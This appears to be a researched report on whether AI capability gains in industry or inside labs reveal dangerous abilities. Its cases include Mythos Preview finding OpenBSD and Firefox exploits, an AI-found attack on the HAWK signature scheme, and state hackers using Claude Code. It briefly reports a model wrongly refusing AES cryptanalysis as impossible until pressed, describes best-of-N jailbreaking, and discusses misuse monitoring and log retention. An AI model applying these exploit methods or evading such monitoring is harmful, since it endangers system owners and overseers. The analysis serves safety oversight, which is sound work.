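| BASF | Over 80% more accurate simulation | The starting program | Simulation |
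| Coolblue (online shop) | Over 5% lower forecast error | Its production forecast | Not stated |
| Schrödinger | Force fields about 4 times as fast | Not stated | Not stated |
| Klarna (payments) | Training speed doubled | Its existing training system | Not stated |
| WPP (advertising) | Up to 10% better predictions | Its baseline models | Research |

In every row of the table, a general model worked inside a search loop with the customer's own verifier. Klarna's engineers come closest to describing a surprise: in three weeks, AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs for them and found what they called "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried". That is a customer testimonial on the seller's website, and it doesn't establish that engineers could not have made the same changes. Google also has no reason to advertise the customers for whom AlphaEvolve found nothing, so the table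 doesn't show how often it succeeds.

An AI system that beats a customer's own program may not beat the best available method. FICO, which sells conventional optimisation software, ran its solver on several of the mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve had set records, and says the solver did better on some of them. FICO is a competitor, but its comparison is a good reason not to assume that every AlphaEvolve result required AI.

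### What Google could see

Google's staff worked on both the FM Logistic and BASF projects, so Google did not have to wait for either company to publish to learn the results. The FM Logistic result became public on March 26, 2026. If FM Logistic started with the private preview in December 2025, the public waited less than four months to hear about it, compared with more than a year for Google's own data centre scheduler.

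Since July 2026, any Google Cloud customer has been able to use AlphaEvolve without a joint project, so Google may now see less of what the system is used for. The customer runs the verifier on its own computers and sends back only the scores (InfoQ, 2026). Google's system still generates the candidate programs, so Google could in principle see that a score had doubled. Without the customer's data and verifier, it might not know whether the program had become twice as good at planning deliveries or at something more worrying.

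### Military logistics

Armed forces have also used AI for decades to help move people and supplies. During the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, the US military planned transport with DART, a specialist planning system built long before today's language models. Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* reports that DART handled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and pieces of cargo at a time, and produced plans in hours that would have taken weeks with older methods.

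There is much less public evidence on newer systems. In March 2025, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a contract with Scale AI for Thunderforge, a project that would use AI agents in military planning, including how to allocate resources across a region. The announcement described the system's purpose but gave no measured results, so it can't show whether a general model now plans military logistics better than older software. Outsiders would probably not learn of such a gain while the results remained classified.

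## Where did the known dangerous gains first come to light?

AI companies found most of the well-documented dangerous gains, usually because they were looking for them. No published case clearly shows an ordinary industrial customer coming across a dangerous capability in its work. In several trials, AI helped people less in practice than test scores had suggested. But customers seldom have a reason to publish what they find, so the lack of published cases is weak evidence that they have found nothing.

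### Claude Mythos Preview

While training Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. According to the model's system card, Anthropic held a 24-hour review before allowing widespread internal use, to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. It had never held such a review before. Staff began using an early version on February 24.

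The model's skill at hacking came to light during internal use, but the person who discovered it was a tester doing his job. NextDraft's *Up in Arms* quotes a Bloomberg story about Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who tried the model while at a wedding in Bali. Within hours, he had found numerous ways to break into systems used around the world. Back in San Francisco, he discovered that the model could build powerful break-in tools by itself. Anthropic pays Carlini to find out whether hackers could misuse its models, according to another part of the story quoted in OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*.

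Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities, and that the ability followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. This supports one part of the worry about industrial use, that better engineering skills can bring dangerous capabilities nobody aimed for.

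Over several weeks, a small team used the model to search real software for unknown flaws. Their simple scaffold gave the model a program and its source code in an isolated environment, with a short request to find a vulnerability. Each copy of the model started from a different file, and a standard tool that detects memory errors served as the verifier. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, 1,000 runs cost less than $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

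The team also repeated an earlier experiment with flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in its Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic found that almost every successful run used the same two flaws, but the model still did better than its predecessors when those two were removed. The test left out some of the browser's defences.

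Anthropic's older tests made the gain look smaller. Mythos Preview solved every Cybench problem Anthropic gave it, on all ten attempts, so that test could no longer measure improvement. On CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce known vulnerabilities from a description, the score rose from 0.67 to 0.83. These scores alone showed a solid improvement, but not that the model had gone from almost never writing a working exploit to doing so routinely.

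Other tests did show the jump. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about 1,000 open-source projects and grades the worst crash they can cause on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, had each reached the third level once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program, on ten targets. AISI tested Mythos Preview separately and also found it a step up from its predecessors. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by the model's ability to combine partial exploits into a complete attack.

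Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for exploits overnight and had complete, working ones by morning. This part of the account most resembles industrial use, since an engineer at any company with the model could have done the same. But the engineers asked for exploits deliberately, rather than discovering the ability while using the model for something else.

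The public first heard about the model on March 26, when Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that Anthropic had accidentally left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store. The draft described the model as far ahead of all others in hacking. A group of early-access customers was already trying the model. Anthropic announced it on April 7 and limited access to partners who would use it for defence. Nolan's report came 30 days after internal use began, and the announcement came 42 days after.

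Such a delay is not unusual. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before releasing it in 2023. The paper says these periods have probably become shorter since, though companies often don't reveal how long they last.

### An attack on a digital signature

A digital signature lets a computer check that a message or website is authentic. HAWK is a signature scheme that was meant to remain secure even against quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) says HAWK's designers included researchers from Leiden and from the Dutch research institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica. HAWK was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

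Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher and Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on a cryptographic scheme. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave project management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model read published papers and ran experiments. One copy rejected the central idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work.

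HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier research had shown that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice, but not whether anyone could find one in HAWK. The model found one, which cut the expected number of steps needed to recover the key for HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, but the designers would have to double the key size to restore the intended security, and HAWK would then lose much of its appeal.

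Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on July 28, between four and eight weeks later. It did not say when the attack was discovered, but staff first had access to the model on February 24, so the public learned of the attack at most about five months after its discovery. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK the day after publication. No production system used HAWK, so the attack put nobody at risk.

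Some of the delay in such cases comes from checking the result. Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The attack does not affect the full cipher. The model found the improvement in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

The AES work also shows how easily a tester could have missed the ability by stopping at the model's first answer. The model initially declined to work on the problem on the grounds that improving on existing attacks was impossible. The researcher replied that models tend to think this and need a good deal of prompting. The model then rewrote its own scaffold to search for new ideas, and found one after a few more messages of encouragement.

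Anthropic and three universities have since built CryptanalysisBench, a public test of how well models can break ciphers. The test came after the capability had been found. But the people who found it were researchers trying to break ciphers, not a company that noticed it by chance.

### Two factoring records

RSA, one of the oldest methods of public-key encryption, is secure only as long as nobody can find the two prime factors of a very large number. Researchers measure progress in factoring on a published set of challenge numbers, and the record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, announced on X that he had factored the 862-bit number RSA-260. Cook (2026) reported this the same day in *New RSA number factored*. On September 19, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number.

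Ivezic reports that in both cases coding agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips, and that the two men ran it on idle machines. Weis's short note *RSA-896* (2026) confirms that he used Claude. It is less clear whether Lu used AI. Scientific American wrote that he seemingly did not, but mentioned conflicting reports from Devin itself. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a news item by kjfriedo on the Czech site Root.cz, credits AI agents as well as graphics chips.

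The standard method for numbers of this size is the general number field sieve, which dates from the 1990s. Its running time for a number *N* grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)).

By this formula, an 896-bit number takes nearly seven times as much work as an 829-bit one. A 1,024-bit number, a size some old systems still use, would take about 30 times as much work as the new record. Ivezic reports that Weis said many organisations with large fleets of graphics chips could now break keys of that size. A 2,048-bit number, the common size today, would take about 35 billion times as much work as the new record.

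Both records became public almost immediately, because Lu and Weis wanted people to know and anyone could check the answer by multiplying two numbers. The work was closer to ordinary engineering than either of the Mythos Preview cases, since moving an old program to faster hardware is much like writing kernels for a new chip, as OpenAI did for Jalapeño. But nobody has measured how long the factoring work would have taken without an agent, so the records are poor evidence of how much AI added.

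### A gain that attackers found first

In one case, malicious customers were the first to see what a system could do. Nolan recounts that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The campaign was already under way when Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, the company investigated, banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations. It told the public in November.

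The attackers had an ordinary product and built the rest of the system themselves, which is how people worry a gain could arise outside the developer. But they were not doing industrial work, and they had strong reasons to hide their results from Anthropic. Anthropic learned of the campaign by monitoring real use, which is some evidence that developers can notice dangerous uses that their pre-release tests did not prevent.

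### When practice lags behind tests

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the laboratory trial with 153 novices that CSIS cites. Over the summer of 2025, participants attempted the same sequence of practical tasks, half with AI models and the internet and half with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group (four people) completed the core sequence, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group (five people). At the time, models already scored better than experts on some written tests of laboratory troubleshooting.

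So few people finished that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It provides little evidence about trained scientists and none about the models of late 2026.

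METR found a similar gap in software. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. A company relying on its engineers' impressions would therefore have reported a productivity gain even though AI had slowed the work.

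An August 2025 update helps explain this. METR gave an AI agent 18 tasks from the same kind of work. The agent's code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use as it stood, because of problems such as missing documentation and poor code quality. Many benchmarks grade software only by automatic tests, so they would have counted the code that passed as a success.

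METR reported in February 2026 that a second experiment, begun in August 2025, did not find the same slowdown. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, although both uncertainty ranges included no effect. Many developers avoided tasks that they would have had to do without AI, which made the people who benefited most from it the hardest to study. METR therefore thought the true gain was probably larger.

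Companies have struggled to make agents reliable enough for regular work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build or run agents and studied 20 systems in detail. About 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to step in, and 74% depended mainly on people to judge their work. Most of these companies therefore lacked the automatic verifier that a long search needs. The survey is a year old, and agents now work alone for much longer.

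Anthropic's staff also overestimated what Mythos Preview had done. In the first weeks of internal use, some of them claimed that the model had made major research contributions by itself. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the speed of its overall progress, partly because testing promising ideas still takes computing power.

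Despite these mistakes, Anthropic relied more on everyday use than on formal tests when it judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research. The model did very well on well-defined tasks that were easy to check, but after weeks of working with it, the company did not think it was close to replacing senior researchers. Internal use can thus show that a test overstated a model's abilities, as well as reveal what a test missed.

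These trials weaken the claim that industrial use generally reveals gains before tests do. They do less to rule out the rarer case in which one company gets an ability that no test has found, because most of them measured the average result across many users. If one company in 100 got such an ability and the other 99 got nothing extra from the model, the average would barely change. Rare results also mattered in the search of OpenBSD, where one run in 1,000 found the worst flaw.

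### Gains that stay secret

Everyone who has studied these cases has had to rely on what companies chose to publish, what leaked and what investigators discovered. A capability is missing from the record if nobody recognised it, or if those who did kept quiet. Because of this selection, the cases outsiders know about may differ systematically from the rest.

Reasons for publishing vary. A factoring record brings its author credit, and Anthropic has a policy of reporting the software flaws its models find. AI developers may also attract customers by showing how powerful their models are, even when that power is alarming. A chip company that found a way to extract secrets from a rival's product would gain nothing by announcing it, and might invite lawsuits or regulation. So gains at AI developers would probably be reported more often than gains at their customers, even if the two were equally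 common.

The absence of known cases at industrial customers proves little. If each dangerous gain at a customer had a 5% chance of becoming public, independently of the others, the chance of hearing about none of 20 such gains would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the chance of publication were 50%, the chance of hearing about none of even five gains would be only about 3%. Nobody knows the real chance of publication, so the record is compatible with no hidden cases or a fair number of them.

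Information about AI developers is patchy too. Delaney and colleagues quote the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* as saying that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments". They add that developers may become less willing to release models that speed up AI research, because those models would also help competitors. If so, the public could stop getting system cards like those that informed it about Mythos Preview.

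A company can show when it made a discovery while keeping the details secret. In April, fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had discovered were fully patched, so Carlini and colleagues could not describe most of them. For some, they published a hash, a short code that is calculated from a document but doesn't reveal its contents. When they release the document, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that Anthropic had the document in April. Outsiders will then be able to measure those delays, but only because Anthropic chose to publish the hashes in advance.

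The record also leaves out failed searches, because a company that looked for a dangerous capability and found none would rarely publish the result. Without those cases, nobody can say how often such searches succeed.

### How the published cases divide

Two of the seven cases in the table came from testing. In one, OpenAI found that its model Astra had reached the company's Critical level for hacking. The other is Mythos Preview, which could also count as internal use because Carlini began on a model that staff had just received. CSIS also describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models under evaluation broke into another company's systems, which would add another testing case.

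Three cases, HAWK and the two factoring records, came from use inside AI companies, in deliberate attempts to break something. One case came from attackers. The last, the drug company's toxic molecules, came from a deliberate experiment with a specialist model and is the only case from another industry.

None of the seven cases fully matches the worry that an industrial customer will discover a dangerous capability in a general model during normal work. There is better evidence for a narrower worry, that staff at an AI developer will find a capability through work that no safety framework requires, as they did with HAWK.

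| Gain | Who saw it first | Setting | Time until public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's hacking ability | Anthropic's tester | Testing, at the start of internal use | 30 days (leak), 42 days (announcement) |
| Astra's hacking ability | OpenAI's evaluators | Testing | Days |
| Attack on HAWK | Anthropic researcher | Research inside a developer | At least 4 weeks, at most 5 months |
| RSA-260 (AI's role disputed) | Cognition employee | Use inside an AI company | Same day |
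| RSA-896 | Anthropic employee | Use inside a developer | Same day |
| Espionage with Claude Code | The attackers | Misuse by customers | About 2 months after detection |
| Toxic molecules | Drug company's scientists | Deliberate experiment in industry | Unknown |

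## When is an engineering gain a sign of danger?

Most engineering gains are harmless, and a safety team would not have enough specialists to investigate them all. A gain can still be a sign of danger if the skill is easy to misuse, if it could speed up AI development, or if it is the visible part of a general rise in ability that has also improved skills such as hacking. A general rise would matter most because it could affect several threats at once, but it is also the hardest to recognise.

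### Skills that are easy to misuse

The drug company's molecule generator produced probable poisons when two scientists reversed its goal. Any system that searches for high scores can be redirected by changing what earns them, so a reviewer can start by asking what else the verifier could reward. An agent that looks for bugs in a chip could look for bugs that leak secret keys. A program that keeps a supply network running when a port closes could find the port whose closure would do the most damage. Reversing the goal of FM Logistic's routing algorithm, by contrast, would only give warehouse workers longer routes.

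By CSIS's definition, a reversed goal is dangerous only if it weakens something that was holding attackers back. A better molecule generator makes a chemical weapon only slightly easier to produce, whereas finding the flaw is often the hard part of hacking. A gain in finding software flaws therefore deserves more attention than a similar gain in designing molecules. This judgement can go out of date as planning tools do more of the work of synthesis, but a reviewer can make it from a description of the tool and its verifier, without the company's private data.

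### How much do better chips and code speed up AI?

Better chips and faster code give AI developers more computing for their money. This effect is easiest to judge against the progress they would make anyway. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimated that progress for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They trained small models with different combinations of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, then compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two factors multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or by a factor of 1.88 per year.

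At that rate, a gain that multiplies useful computing power by *g* equals ln *g* / ln 1.88 years of ordinary progress. The table shows the result for the chip and data centre gains described earlier.

| Gain | *g* | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's scheduler for Google's data centres | 1.007 | 4 days |
| AlphaEvolve's kernel for training Gemini | 1.01 | 6 days |
| Smaller matrix engines on OpenAI's Jalapeño | At most 1.11 | At most 2 months |
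| A hypothetical chip twice as fast | 2 | 13 months |

These conversions are rough because Patel and Han used small models and public methods. If large developers improve faster, each gain is worth even less time. But small gains add up, and twenty kernels that each saved 1% would together be worth about four months.

Faster code takes effect as soon as engineers install it, while a chip has to be manufactured first. OpenAI published the first performance results for its Jalapeño chip nine months after tape-out, and filling data centres with a new chip takes longer. Nesov, on the forum LessWrong, expects an NVIDIA system announced for 2027 to reach most of its eventual volume only in 2029. On that schedule, a design method invented today that doubled the speed of AI chips might need about three years to have its full effect. If efficiency rose 1.88-fold each year, it would have increased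 6.6-fold by then without the new method. Safety staff would therefore have years to notice the consequences of a gain in chip design, but perhaps only days to notice those of a gain in code.

AI's help with research inside the developers seems to have a much larger effect than any of these. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the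 evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

A doubled pace is close to Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic wrote in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR (2026), in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In September, however, Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 below that threshold in its system card.

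*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous blogger, offers a less alarming explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. Anthropic's progress sped up similarly in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning later, in which case AI's help with research explains less of the acceleration.

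Better chips could matter more if computing power becomes the main limit on AI research. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which more capable models contribute more research labour, and the added effort produces still more capable models. Davidson argues that the recent doubling rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop this loop, but that such a shortage could still slow it later. A large gain in chip design would then ease the shortage that was slowing AI research.

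### Do abilities rise together?

If abilities in different fields rise together, an unexpected gain in chip design is a warning about hacking too. Researchers often summarise many fields with a single score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The web summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index uses item response theory, which puts models and benchmarks on one scale. In a common form of the theory, the expected score of a model with ability *C* on a benchmark of difficulty *D* is

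1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* sets how steeply scores rise with ability. If *a* is 1, a one-unit gain in ability raises a score of 50% to 73%, but raises a score of 95% only to 98%. Because every benchmark shares the scale, the method can also predict how a model would do on a test it has not taken.

Some measures do speed up at about the same time. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to grow 90% faster in April 2024. The time horizon that METR measures began to grow 40% faster that October. The percentages are not directly comparable because the two measures have different units.

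In a separate analysis, Epoch AI looked at four measures around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Three accelerated, but a single straight line best fitted the whole history of the fourth, which is based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions.

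This suggests that a model's skills in different fields improve together when developers train for them in similar ways. In both chip design and hacking, a model can use tools, make many attempts and check the results, so skills in these two fields probably improve together more closely than skills in chip design and laboratory biology. Fable 5.1 made a large gain in scientific work with no rise in the biologists' ratings, which is compatible with this.

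A capability index can make the evidence that abilities rise together look stronger than it is. It gives each model one number even when the model's abilities differ widely between fields, so the useful information is how far individual scores depart from the index's prediction. Almost all scores have also risen since 2022, and any two rising series will look correlated. A better test is whether two fields jump in the same release. Mythos Preview is one example, because Anthropic attributes its leap in hacking to general improvements. But one release can't show how often this happens, or whether a jump in chip design would have revealed the leap in hacking.

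### Gains from narrow optimisers

Many industrial gains can't be part of a general rise in AI capability because no general model improved. The program that AlphaEvolve produced for FM Logistic can only route warehouse workers. The Gemini models that wrote it did not change, so the gain is not evidence that they had become better at hacking. Kinaxis's largest cut in planning time did not involve a language model.

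The method that produced a narrow gain can be useful for other problems even if the resulting program isn't. Anthropic's search for flaws in OpenBSD worked much like a search for a better circuit. If a chip company discovers a much better way to organise 10,000 attempts at a circuit design, an attacker with enough money and a verifier for exploits could copy it to search for flaws in software.

An investigator can distinguish these cases by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a company adopts a new model and a new scaffold in the same month, and its success rate on a set of design problems rises from 20% to 60%. The investigator runs the old model in the new scaffold and gets 55%. Most of the gain then came from the scaffold, and the investigator should check whether a similar scaffold would help with hacking. If the old model had stayed at 20% in the new scaffold and the new model had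 reached 60% in the old one, a general rise in capability would be more likely, and the investigator should test the new model in other fields. The company can only make this comparison if it still has the old scaffold and access to the old model.

### Could perplexity replace the missing tests?

Tracking perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, might provide warning of a general rise in capability without a separate test for every field. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argued in November that developers should use it as a shared measure, and published OpenAI's own record.

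A language model reads text in tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. For a text of *N* tokens, where *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, the log-perplexity is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*,

and the perplexity is e^*L*. Log-perplexity is also called loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a loss of 0.69. Lower is better.

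OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of their training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and says models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47%, so the newer model could compress the same code into about 23% fewer bits.

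Most of this improvement is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the record, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. 凤凰网 gives METR's range as 4 to 10 times and adds that ECI has not accelerated as much.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and says that "we may not be testing for them today" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). At the faster rate, OpenAI would go from 0.732 in late November to 0.70 in early February 2027 and 0.68 in late March. At the slower rate, it would take about a year and a half to reach 0.70.

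The faster rate may not last. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of saved-up research at once. The measurements are also uncertain. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small, and that a change in how GPT-4o divides text into tokens may have affected the scores. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

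Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to limit development. The most important for detection is that loss misses everything a model learns after pretraining. 凤凰网 reports the figures, with ability measured on Anthropic's version of ECI.

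| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 (it has a lower loss) but scores 12 points lower on ability. An alarm based on loss would have flagged GPT-4.5 and missed o3. Loss has followed ability more closely in recent Claude models. Across seven of them from June to November 2026, three unreleased, the correlation between loss and ability is about −0.95. But both improved over those six months, so a strong correlation was likely anyway.

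The two companies' losses are not comparable, because each company measures loss on its own code and divides text into tokens in its own way. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. If one model divides a file into 250 tokens with a loss of 0.76 per token and another into 400 tokens with a loss of 0.475, both have a total loss of 190 and predict the file equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would correct for the difference in tokens. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set, which would remove the difference in code.

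Kaplan's other two objections are that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, and that a cap on pretraining might push them towards heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. These objections matter less for detection because both arise when a developer faces a limit, and a company that uses loss as an internal warning has no reason to distort it.

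A more basic weakness of perplexity for industrial use is that pretraining ends before a customer gets the model, so the loss stays the same however much a customer such as a chip company improves its scaffold, data or verifier. A sharp fall in loss can be a sign that a developer's next model may be stronger in fields the developer doesn't test, but it doesn't show which fields. Kaplan proposes tracking loss together with a general index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and the extent to which AI speeds up AI research. Unlike loss, an index would register gains from reinforcement learning, but it would still miss a customer's additions unless someone tested the customer's system.

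### Most alarms would be false

Even a good screen for dangerous capability gains produces mostly false alarms when those gains are rare. Suppose companies report 1,000 engineering gains in a year, and 2% of them, or 20, accompany a dangerous gain. A screen that catches 80% of those 20 flags 16 and misses four. If it also flags 10% of the other 980, that adds 98 false alarms. Only 16 of the 114 flags, or about one in seven, then point to a dangerous gain. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the true rates.

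Restricting all 114 systems would therefore be a mistake in 98 cases. But the screen still reduces the work. If a thorough check takes three specialist-days, checking only the flagged gains takes 342 specialist-days, compared with 3,000 for checking every gain.

Suppose the thorough check confirms 90% of the real dangers it examines and wrongly confirms 5% of the rest. It would confirm about 14 real cases and five false ones, so roughly three in four confirmed cases would be real. The check is this reliable only if it makes different mistakes from the screen. If the screen flags models whose benchmark scores have jumped, a second set of similar benchmarks would probably repeat its errors, because a model trained too narrowly on that kind of test could do well on both.

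The second check should instead measure the dangerous skill directly, on the system the company uses. For a tool that finds bugs in chips, specialists could plant exploitable flaws in a test design and check whether the tool finds them and can show how an attacker would use them. If the gain is faster AI code, they would measure how much sooner a whole training project finishes. If they suspect a general rise in capability, they would run the existing hacking and biology tests on the new model, with safeguards off and a budget as large as the company's.

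The share of the screen's flags that are correct depends heavily on how common dangerous gains are. If they accompany 0.2% of reports instead of 2%, fewer than 2% of flags are correct. If they accompany 10%, nearly half are. Whoever runs the screen would also have to check a random sample of unflagged gains. Otherwise, the four dangerous gains it missed would stay hidden and nobody would know its error rate.

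## How much sampling of real use would catch a jump, and who could do it?

Where records of industrial AI use exist, reading about a thousand well-chosen sessions could be enough to catch a jump in capability, as long as the readers can recognise one. Someone would then have to check whether the gain is dangerous. Developers and cloud companies hold records of much of this use, but they search them mainly for misuse. Some users leave no records that an outsider can reach.

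### Who holds the records

Depending on the contract, the model's developer, a cloud provider that resells the model, or only the company using it may keep a copy of the company's prompts. By default, OpenAI keeps logs from its API, the interface through which customers' programs call its models, for up to 30 days. It uses these logs, which may include prompts and responses, to look for abuse.

Approved customers can get zero data retention (ZDR), which means the developer doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers once the model has responded. The developer may still learn something, because Anthropic keeps the results of its automated misuse checks even for these customers. Some features also aren't covered by ZDR. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists batch processing as one of them, because it requires storing data for 29 days. Batch processing is a natural choice for a company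 that wants thousands of attempts at one problem.

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' data retention for Fable, Mythos and any later models of similar ability, even for customers who otherwise have zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one works.

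OpenAI agreed about the problem but chose another solution. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 19, 2026), it promised to keep offering ZDR and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The system's automated programs look for patterns across a customer's requests, while the content stays on the customer's own infrastructure or under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert, but none of the content.

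Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that the company designed with more than 100 customers, many of whom had found the 30-day rule hard to accept. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's programs check a rolling window of traffic. Warnings go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. On November 25, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the system was in public beta.

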